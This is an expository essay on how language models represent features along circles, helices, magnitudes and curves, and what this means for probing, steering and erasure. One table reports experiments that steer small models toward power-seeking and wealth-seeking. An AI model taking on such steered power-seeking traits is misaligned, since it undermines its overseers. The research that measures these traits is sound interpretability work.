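In an idealized version, Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is 360 / 7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round a circle of radius one. The table shows the result of adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to each day.

| Day | Position | After adding Tuesday − Monday | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.62, 0.78) | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (0.25, 1.56) | Wednesday |
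| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.60, 1.76) | Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−1.28, 1.22) | Thursday |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−1.28, 0.35) | Thursday |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (−0.60, −0.19) | Friday |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.25, 0.00) | Monday |

A linear probe can detect each day in this arrangement. A probe for Thursday can use Thursday's position as its weights. The dot product is then 1 with Thursday, 0.62 with Wednesday and Friday, and negative with the other days, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 picks out Thursday. The same method works for the other six days.

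Word arithmetic that adds the difference between Monday and Tuesday to each day gives the correct next day for only three of the seven. Adding it to Thursday gives a point that is still closest to Thursday, at a distance of 0.87, while Friday is 1.69 away. Excluding the query words, as analogy tests usually do, would make the answer Wednesday. The method fails because the step to the next day points upwards on Monday's side of the circle and downwards on Thursday's.

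Averaging the next-day differences over all seven pairs doesn't produce a steering vector. Each day appears once as the later day and once as the earlier one, so the average is exactly zero. This would be true of any arrangement of the seven days, so a zero average is not evidence of a circle. If a researcher left out the pair from Sunday to Monday, the other six differences would add up to Sunday − Monday, and the resulting "next day" vector would point from Monday to Sunday, the day before it.

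A rotation works for every day. Turning the plane by 51.4 degrees moves (x, y) to

(0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y),

which takes Thursday, (−0.90, 0.43), to (−0.90, −0.43), the position of Friday. A rotation by a fixed angle is still linear in the mathematical sense, because it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix. A later layer could do this in one step.

Mean differences also still work for a fixed target. Friday minus the average of the other six days is (−1.05, −0.51), and adding twice this vector to any day gives a point whose nearest day is Friday. A steering vector can therefore change any day to Friday, but no single vector can move every day forward by one.

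Erasure has to remove both dimensions. Projecting out Monday's direction, (1, 0), leaves only the second entry of each position. These entries are all different, so a seven-way linear probe can still identify every day, though the gap between Tuesday and Wednesday shrinks from 0.87 to 0.19. By the LEACE theorem, the day is hidden from linear probes only when all seven days have the same average position, and removing a single direction can't achieve that here.

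### Circles in real models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split its coordinates into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. A location is reducible because latitude and longitude are roughly independent. A dog's breed is also reducible if each breed has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed.

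Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper uses two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, over all rotations of the axes. For the seven ideal days it is 1.95 bits, where zero would mean independence. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around a straight line, and a high value suggests a reducible feature. This score gives weaker evidence that the seven ideal days are irreducible, because a line through any two of them contains 29% of the probability. Points spread all around the circle would score lower, so it matters whether a model ever represents anything between two days.

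Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features without choosing them in advance. An autoencoder tends to learn many similar directions spread around a circle, because describing the circle with only two would make both active for almost every point, which its training penalizes. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped directions with high cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time.

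In GPT-2 small, Engels et al. sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of two irreducibility scores. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and again found days and months, but no other clearly irreducible feature that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them, so the search is weak evidence about how many concepts need more than one dimension.

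One would also expect a calendar circle from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are. Moving every month along by one leaves these statistics unchanged, just as rotating a circle leaves it unchanged. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of word embeddings and find matching shapes in large language models. The circle remains even without the sentences in which two months appear together, much as the arithmetic of "king" and "queen" still worked after similar deletions.

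A circle that comes from the statistics of text may have no function in the model. To test whether models use it, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct, of 49 | Month questions correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't use them for this task. It does no better than guessing, which would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right. Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers about weekdays, 13 were exactly one day early. Moving slightly too little around the circle would produce this mistake, but so would miscounting.

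For the interventions, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe with two outputs, the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They then edited the activation at the day's token in three steps:

1. Choose a different day and calculate its point on the circle.
2. Put that point into the activation in place of the original one.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that it no longer indicates the original day.

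In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the logit of the new answer above that of the old one by 2.58 on average. A probe fitted in the plane that the autoencoder had found did slightly worse at that layer, with 2.01. But when both layer-8 probes were applied at layer 6, the autoencoder's still achieved 2.32, while the other had essentially no effect. This suggests that the plane, which the autoencoder found without labels, is not just an accident of fitting a circle to labelled days.

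The edit also usually did better than replacing the five strongest directions of variation. That comparison is biased towards the circle, because the replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still indicate the old day.

These results are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't show that the models compute the answer by rotating around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and others, which found that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition, even though it represents those concepts on a circle.

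### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary numbers have a more elaborate structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix C times a list of nine functions:

activation(a) ≈ C · [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ].

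The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each period T adds a circle. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with period 10 because they have the same last digit. The circle with period 2 reduces to a single direction, since its sine is zero for every whole number and its cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Evenness therefore needs only one dimension, rather than the two needed for the last digit. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full structure a generalized helix.

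They tested the fit by copying its reconstruction of one number's activation into a question about another number. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the answer for the copied number, as a percentage of the rise from copying the full activation. Each figure comes from the layer where that method worked best. The helix, circle and polynomial fits each use at most nine numbers per activation. In the remainder task, even the full activation raised the logit by only 0.98, so small differences in the logit become large differences in percentage.

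| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Nine strongest directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition, the helix preserves most of what the model uses and does better than the nine directions along which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. For multiplying by 1.5, however, the helix does clearly worse than those nine directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that numbers may have further structure that the helix misses.

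They propose that the models add by combining angles, as one adds hours on a clock. On the last-digit circle, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72, the position of 2. The last digit of 12 is indeed 2. Adding the two vectors gives a very different result. Their sum points to 216 degrees, the position of 6, which is the average of 7 and 5. To add angles, a model has to multiply coordinates, as in

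cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. For the other two models, the evidence is mainly that the activation at the last token matches the helix for the sum.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

In the autoencoder's plane, the days cluster at seven separate points. Engels and colleagues looked for a continuous circle by testing whether Mistral's activations for intermediate times fall between these points. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

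Gupta and colleagues tested this with 22 different hours on each of the seven days, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations shifted in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Over 99% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the early–late direction outside the plane changed it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours, so time of day is evidently represented outside the plane.

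Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, probably because that layer is close to the output. The weekday names in the output explain part of the stepped pattern, and the researchers are cautious about how well low sensitivity identifies real states. Weekdays are also naturally discrete, so colours or numbers might behave differently. The month circle in Mistral has at least one meaningful point between months, since "winter" falls between December and January.

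### What the circles refute

The weekday circle contradicts the claim that every feature has a single direction. Whether it contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition there had confused two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, and the other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second much more important. On his reading, a representation is linear if

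- features combine by addition, so that an activation is the sum of the vectors for the features present, and
- a feature grows by scaling, so that a stronger presence of the same feature gives a longer vector in the same direction.

A circle can satisfy both conditions. Each day is then a ray from the centre, with its angle giving the day and its length giving the strength. Olah argues that evidence from probes and steering still counts, because a test for Friday alone involves only one ray, which behaves just like a one-dimensional feature.

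The measurements support this reading fairly well. When Engels and colleagues varied both the angle and the distance from the centre in Mistral, the angle determined the day. Gupta and colleagues found that sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation along one day's ray. When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the activation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday mostly shifted all seven days together without changing their arrangement, as expected if the context and the day combine by addition. Gupta and colleagues ran these tests to see whether the circle was continuous, but the results also fit Olah's two conditions.

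Scaling a vector is harder to interpret on the helix. Suppose the helix's straight component is zero for the number 0. Doubling the vector for 10 then gives it the straight component of 20 but the angles of 10, so the result is neither a stronger 10 nor a 20.

Engels and colleagues read the hypothesis in the narrower way, as it was often stated, and dispute only the claim that each feature lies on a line. They agree that their circles are linear in the sense of lying in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Their revised hypothesis keeps the sum and replaces each direction with a matrix:

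activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

For the weekday feature, f holds two numbers, the cosine and sine of the day's angle, and the two columns of V span the plane of the circle. A one-dimensional feature is the special case in which V has a single column. The subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular, so superposition still works.

A defender of one direction per feature could correctly describe the circle as two such features, the horizontal and vertical positions, but neither position means much alone. A horizontal position of 0.62, for example, could be Tuesday or Sunday. The two features therefore don't meet the other half of the original definition, which requires features to make sense independently.

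A better reply is that there are seven features, one for each day. Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored five unrelated features as a pentagon in two dimensions, and seven days could form a heptagon for the same reason. Olah himself suggests that if a value such as "midnight on Tuesday" lay between two days, that would be a reason to speak of one multidimensional feature. Gupta and colleagues found almost nothing between the days, which makes this reply stronger than it was in 2024. But on this account the calendar order is a by-product of the training text, and the account doesn't explain addition, where GPT-J appears to use the angles themselves.

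There is also a risk of saving the hypothesis by redefining its terms. In the discussion under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith says that "feature" there means a direction with a specific function in the model, and that a vaguer definition could rescue the claim. Lee and colleagues' proposed test shows how much the result depends on the definition. They count the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong form, but their condition for forming a feature allows a probe with several outputs, and a two-output probe that recovers the day's position meets that condition.

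The narrow reading makes more specific predictions, but it is wrong for days of the week. It predicts that one vector will turn each day into the next, and this fails. Olah's reading still holds and explains why many linear methods keep working. However, it doesn't specify how many dimensions a concept needs, and some methods fail if a researcher gets that number wrong.

### From a direction to a subspace

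Let V be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the feature's subspace. For an activation a, measured from the centre of the circle, Vᵀa gives its coordinates in the subspace. The four operations then become the following, where R is a rotation and t is a target position.

| Operation | One direction v | Subspace V |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | one difference vector for all pairs | a matrix fitted to all pairs |
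| Read | v · a | Vᵀa |
| Change | a + λv | a + V(t − Vᵀa) to set a value, or a + V(RVᵀa − Vᵀa) to rotate |
| Remove | a − (v · a)v | a − VVᵀa |

**Comparison** changes most. The difference between two days gives the correct step between them, but not from other starting days. A matrix can represent a step that depends on the starting point, and Merullo and colleagues' linear maps from countries to capitals already have this form. But an unrestricted matrix for activations with 4,096 entries has about 16.8 million numbers, so fitting it takes far more examples than finding a difference vector. Restricting the matrix to the plane of the circle reduces that to four numbers.

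**Probing** needs the least change, since a classifier with one output per day works as before. But seven yes-or-no probes can all be accurate without revealing that the days form a circle. Finding the circle requires comparing the probes' weights or fitting the two coordinates directly. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares ways of estimating the whole subspace, including from a classifier's weights, from the covariance between activations and labels, and with LEACE. These methods can find different subspaces, because the plane spanned by a classifier's weights may not be the plane that contains the average activations for the days.

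**Steering** has to account for the current value. Gupta and colleagues subtract the average for the day in the prompt and add the average for the target day, so the steering vector is an ordinary mean difference that depends on the starting day. Another method, DAS, copies the coordinates in a learned subspace from one run of the model to another, and researchers choose the number of dimensions in advance. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane and treats both adding a vector and projecting one out as special cases. The plane is meant to contain the direction of one target behaviour, so the rotation doesn't imply that the behaviour is two-dimensional. The path also matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that straight-line steering between distant days can skip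 the days between them.

**Erasure** can remove more than one direction. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) defines the linear version as projecting out a subspace with k dimensions, and *LEACE* handles any number of labels. What is removed still depends on the choice of labels. Applying LEACE to the ideal circle with the label "Friday or not" removes only Friday's direction. On the remaining axis, Friday is at zero, with three days on each side. No yes-or-no linear probe can then beat a constant guess about Friday, but a seven-way probe can still identify it as the day in the middle.

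Given labels for all seven days, LEACE removes both dimensions of the ideal circle. In a real model, the average activations for the seven days won't lie exactly in a plane, so LEACE may have to remove up to six dimensions. Removing only the visible circle could leave the day readable from the rest of the activation, which is why Engels and colleagues replaced the rest with its average in their interventions.

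## Features encoded by curves or by magnitude

The weekday circle needs two dimensions, but a linear probe can still read the day from them. If a network stores a feature in a vector's length instead of its direction, a linear probe may fail to detect it, no matter how many dimensions the probe can use.

### Two circles

Suppose that activations without a feature are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and activations with it around a circle of radius 2, both centred on the origin. Both groups average (0, 0), so the mean-difference vector is zero. If the groups are the same size, logistic regression learns zero weights and assigns every activation a probability of 0.5. LEACE leaves the activations unchanged because, by its theorem, groups with equal means contain no linear information about the feature to erase.

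Yet the squared length, x² + y², is 1 for every activation without the feature and 4 for every activation with it, so any threshold between 1 and 4 separates the groups perfectly. A network can also separate them without squaring. The outputs of four ReLU neurons with inputs x, −x, y and −y add up to |x| + |y|, which is at most about 1.41 on the inner circle and at least 2 on the outer one. A linear probe could therefore read the feature one layer later.

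Even in the original activations, a threshold on one coordinate beats chance. No point on the inner circle has an x above 1, but a third of the outer circle does. The rule "the feature is present if x is above 1" is therefore right for all of the inner circle and a third of the outer one, an accuracy of two thirds. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it minimizes a convex penalty rather than the number of mistakes, which isn't convex. The AUROC of x doesn't reveal the rule either. It is exactly 0.5 because both groups are symmetric around zero.

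No single steering vector can add the feature to every activation. For example, adding (1, 0) moves (1, 0) to the outer circle but moves (−1, 0) to the origin. Doubling every activation does add the feature, and dividing each activation by its length hides it completely. But nobody would find either edit by looking for a direction.

### Tokens stored by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a magnitude-based code in small trained networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector, called its state. The networks in the study were GRUs, which have learned gates that control how much of each new input enters the state. The task was to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat it. Networks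 of every size learned to do this with 95 to 100% accuracy.

A natural linear guess is that each position in the sequence has its own subspace of the state. To test this, Csordás and colleagues froze each network, learned a rotation of its state, and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with their values from another sequence. If the assignment is right, the network should repeat the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens and an edit based on magnitude. The table gives the accuracy of each edit.

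| Dimensions of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edit based on size | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the smallest networks, the gates close gradually as the sequence goes on, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A gives

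(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The first entry is larger, so the network outputs A. It receives this output as its next input and can subtract (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). Now the second entry is larger, so the network outputs B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives A again. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

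A linear probe can only test whether a value is above some threshold, which isn't enough to read the second token reliably, just as it isn't enough to find the second digit of a number. If the eight possible sequences of A and B are equally common, the best linear probe is 100% accurate for the first token, 75% for the second and 62.5% for the third. A generic nonlinear probe doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the real networks with 64 dimensions, neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the sequence when it had to predict all the tokens at once, but a probe designed to decode and remove the tokens in order was 98% accurate.

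The edit that worked is, perhaps surprisingly, a vector addition. To change the token at position j, Csordás and colleagues added

sⱼ × (vector of the new token − vector of the old token),

where the scale sⱼ shrinks mostly exponentially with j. They learned the token vectors and the scales. In the example, changing the second token from B to A adds 0.1 × (1, −1), which turns (1.01, 0.1) into (1.11, 0), and the network would then repeat A, A, A. When they stopped the scale from shrinking exponentially, accuracy fell to 21%. So an onion code defeats reading by dot product and removal by projection, but steering by addition survives if one knows the position and the current token.

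The size-based edit also works in the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence for an onion code is stronger in the small networks because linear edits failed there, while the same linear method succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. Those networks cannot peel off a token after producing it.

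In Olah's reading of the linear representation hypothesis, a longer vector in the same direction means a stronger presence of the same feature. The weekday circle is compatible with this reading, but the onion is not, because in the onion a longer vector in A's direction means that A came earlier.

### Magnitude in transformers

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar codes could arise there, because large language models also have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few dimensions. However, their own larger networks used separate subspaces instead of an onion. An onion also gives access to tokens only in a fixed order. A transformer has much less need for one, because it keeps an activation for every token and its attention heads can read any of them directly.

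The rescaling before each layer of a transformer can also erase a difference in length or make it linearly readable. If an activation contained only the two coordinates from the circle example, rescaling it to length one would put both circles in the same place. If it also had a third entry that was always 1, rescaling would change that entry to 0.71 on the inner circle and 0.45 on the outer one, and a linear probe could then read the feature perfectly. A researcher who probed only the unscaled activation would miss this.

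Lengths, like angles, also depend on the choice of coordinates. If a network tripled the x-coordinate and the next layer undid this, lengths on the inner circle would range from 1 to 3 and those on the outer circle from 2 to 6, so no threshold on length would separate the two circles. Yao and colleagues conclude that statements about absolute lengths hold only if rotations, reflections and shifts are the only transformations that count as mere changes of description.

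### Why a representation might bend

The evidence for magnitude codes comes from small networks, but researchers have found curved representations in many large language models. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose an explanation that starts by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. The distance between two years is the number of years separating them, and the distance between two dates in the calendar is the number of days separating them, counted in whichever direction is shorter. If nearby values have nearby activations and no two values have the same activation, the activations for years must form a curve and those for dates must form a closed loop.

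The years may lie on a curve rather than a straight line because a curve lets the next layer compute more functions of the year. Let z run from 0 at the start of a century to 1 at its end. If the network stores only z, a dot product in the next layer can compute only multiples of z. If it stores the pair (z, z²), the years lie on a parabola, and the dot product with (1, −1) is z − z², which is 0 at both ends of the century and reaches its maximum of 0.25 in the middle. A later neuron can then detect the middle of the century in one step. Further powers of z would let the next layer read more functions and would bend the curve into more dimensions. Modell and colleagues offer this explanation as a working hypothesis and don't show that training rewards bending.

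They also prove how distances along such a curve relate to distances between the values. For two activations of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that for nearby values this cosine is about 1 − c·d², where d is the distance between the values and c is a constant. The straight-line distance is then about √(2c) × d. Adding up many short steps gives

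length along the curve = √(2c) × distance along the feature.

The straight-line distance between two faraway points has no such relation to the feature, because the line cuts the corner.

In GPT-2 small, the years 1900 to 1999 lie along the curve in calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years are further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues then measured years by the logarithm of 2019 − year, 2019 being the year GPT-2 was released, and got a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The scale is sensible for a model trained on recent text, but they introduced it after calendar distance had failed to fit, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For dates in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, calendar distance had a correlation of 0.97.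 Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, though the distances were less regular.

Modell and colleagues estimated lengths by adding up steps between neighbouring points. A single false shortcut can cause a large error, so researchers often have to remove shortcuts by hand. For the text embeddings, the distances fitted only after Modell and colleagues discarded all but a few main directions of variation, although the discarded directions often contained clear structure too.

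### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to predict when a line will end in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it adds up the lengths of the tokens. It represents the running count on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. A family of sparse features divides this curve into sections. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, the brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

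Attention heads then "twist" the curves, which can help with counting. In a simplified example where counts are angles on a circle, the dot product of two counts' positions is largest when the counts are equal. Turning the current count forward five steps before comparing it with the line width makes the dot product largest when exactly five characters are left.

T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, found features whose response rises and then falls with position in the line. Each such feature is a single direction, so a linear method can find it, but it covers only one section of the curve. T-Tech also reports that automatically generated descriptions of these features often miss their role in counting. A researcher could therefore collect many accurate directions without noticing that together they represent a count.

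### Where a straight step leads

Steering along a straight line can move an activation off the parabola. The start of the century is at (0, 0) and its end is at (1, 1), so the difference vector is (1, 1). Adding half of it to the start gives (0.5, 0.5), but the middle of the century is at (0.5, 0.25). The first entry of the steered activation indicates the middle of the century, but the neuron that detects the middle computes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as it would at either end. The later layers receive a combination that never occurs in normal use, and training did not determine how they should respond to it.

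The right direction for a small step also changes along the curve. It is (1, 2z), which goes from (1, 0) at the start to (1, 2) at the end, so the difference vector (1, 1) is right only in the middle, at z = 1/2.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, propose a method that follows the bend:

1. Map the training activations into a new space that includes products of their entries, and keep the main directions of variation there.
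2. In that space, subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it.
3. For each token the model generates, map the current activation into the space, add a multiple of the difference, and map the result back.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the mapping had left out.

A straight step in the new space becomes a curved one among the activations. The method, called kernel PCA, compares pairs of activations a and b with the formula (a · b + γ)ᵖ, where γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. This has the same effect as listing all the products, without having to list them. The method can't map points in the new space back to activations exactly, so the third step uses an approximation.

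Raval and colleagues first tested curved steering on artificial data, with two groups of points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. On large spheres, where the patches are nearly flat, straight and curved steering did about equally well. On small spheres, straight steering pushed points far from the data, while curved steering deviated from the data about a third as much.

They then steered two small language models. The first four rows of the table give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last four give the increase in another model's rating of free-form text, on a scale of 100.

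| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
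| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but with free-form text it won three, lost four and tied one. The paper's claim of consistent improvement therefore holds only when the model chooses between two letters. Even the multiple-choice results are hard to interpret for Phi-3.5-mini. Straight steering barely changed that model's multiple-choice answers but raised its free-form ratings by 61 to 90 points, so the straight edits in the multiple-choice test may have been too weak. The ratings also measure only the trait, so a very rude response can score highly without being a good answer.

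The direct evidence for curvature also has a weakness. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress the activations, then compared the shortest path between two activations with the straight-line distance between their compressed versions. They treat a ratio far from 1 as evidence against linearity, but they measure the two lengths in different spaces. If the autoencoder shrank all distances by a factor of five, flat data would give a ratio of 5.

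The method needs much more computation and data than ordinary steering, which adds one stored vector. For each token, kernel PCA has to compare the new activation with the training activations and then estimate how to map the result back to activation space. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each behaviour, while contrastive activation addition used at most 1,000 questions. They tested no model with more than 4 billion parameters. For free-form text, these results don't justify the extra computation and data.

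### The cylindrical hypothesis

Steering could also be unreliable even if no concept is encoded by a curve. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep one fixed direction for each concept. They drop Park and colleagues' assumption that independent concepts have perpendicular directions, an assumption that fits poorly with superposition.

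For each input, the hypothesis defines an axis as the vector from the input's activation to one that would produce fluent text with the target concept. The axis is the sum of contributions from several concepts, whose sideways parts, perpendicular to the axis, cancel out. A steering vector estimated from other inputs rarely points exactly along the axis. Its sideways part may favour the target concept or a competing one, depending on its direction in a plane perpendicular to the axis. The hypothesis is named after the axis and the directions around it.

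Suppose the axis is (2, 0). It could be the sum of (1, 1) for the target concept and (1, −1) for politeness, or of (1, −1) for the target and (1, 1) for politeness. The steering vector (2, 0.5) leans towards the target in the first case and towards politeness in the second. Someone who knows only the axis can measure how far the vector leans, but can't tell whether leaning that way helps. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result and report finding the predicted structure in experiments with 100 concepts and several models.

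This explains why steering is unreliable but doesn't offer a new way to steer, so there is no gain to compare with Curveball's. If the explanation is right, researchers can't predict the effect on an individual input from difference vectors alone, however accurately they measure those vectors. The proof doesn't rule out predictions that use other evidence. In the example, the ambiguity disappears once a researcher knows the target's own direction, which they could find using pairs of texts matched for politeness. Curved steering would be the wrong remedy here, because every concept still has a straight direction.

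### A map that can find anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interpretability methods need limits on the nonlinear functions they use, even if networks can store features in curves and magnitudes. Without such limits, one of the main tests of whether a network uses a feature would be meaningless.

The test, called causal abstraction, checks whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A researcher chooses an invertible map from activations to new coordinates and lets some of those coordinates stand for one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then copies these coordinates from one run into another and maps the result back to activations. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if the variable were changed in the same way. The rotations that Csordás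 and colleagues learned for their recurrent networks are maps of this kind.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves the task. They assume, among other things, that no two inputs produce the same activation and that every output is reachable from every layer. The map can then determine the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and select an activation that happens to produce the required output, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

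Researchers have to learn the map from examples in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether this still happens when the map is learned. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. On Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, a nonlinear map made the algorithm fit with 100% accuracy. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map fitted nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map fitted nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model.

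The learned maps worked on new sentences, so they weren't memorizing individual examples. But they failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that captured how the model represents word order should not depend on the names.

### What could replace linearity

Linearity is useful in these tests partly because a linear map can compute little on its own. Even so, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the safeguard is imperfect. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be, and they suggest studying the trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Their experiments and the onion networks suggest some other restrictions that could also limit what the map computes.

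The most important precaution is to fix a small family of shapes before fitting anything. In the 64-dimensional recurrent networks, the size-based edit has about 2,200 trained parameters, roughly as many as it takes to specify a rotation of the same space. Csordás and colleagues also had an independent reason to choose its form, because they had seen the gates close gradually. Its success is therefore much stronger evidence than the success of an eight-layer map chosen for its flexibility. The helix for numbers also used only nine functions, and it stopped working when Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers.

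A researcher can also fit the same map to a network with random weights, a check similar to the control tasks for probes. The eight-layer map would fail this check, since it fitted the untrained model as well as the trained one. Testing on values absent from training, such as new names or a missing range of years, also helps detect a map that has learned a separate rule for each value.

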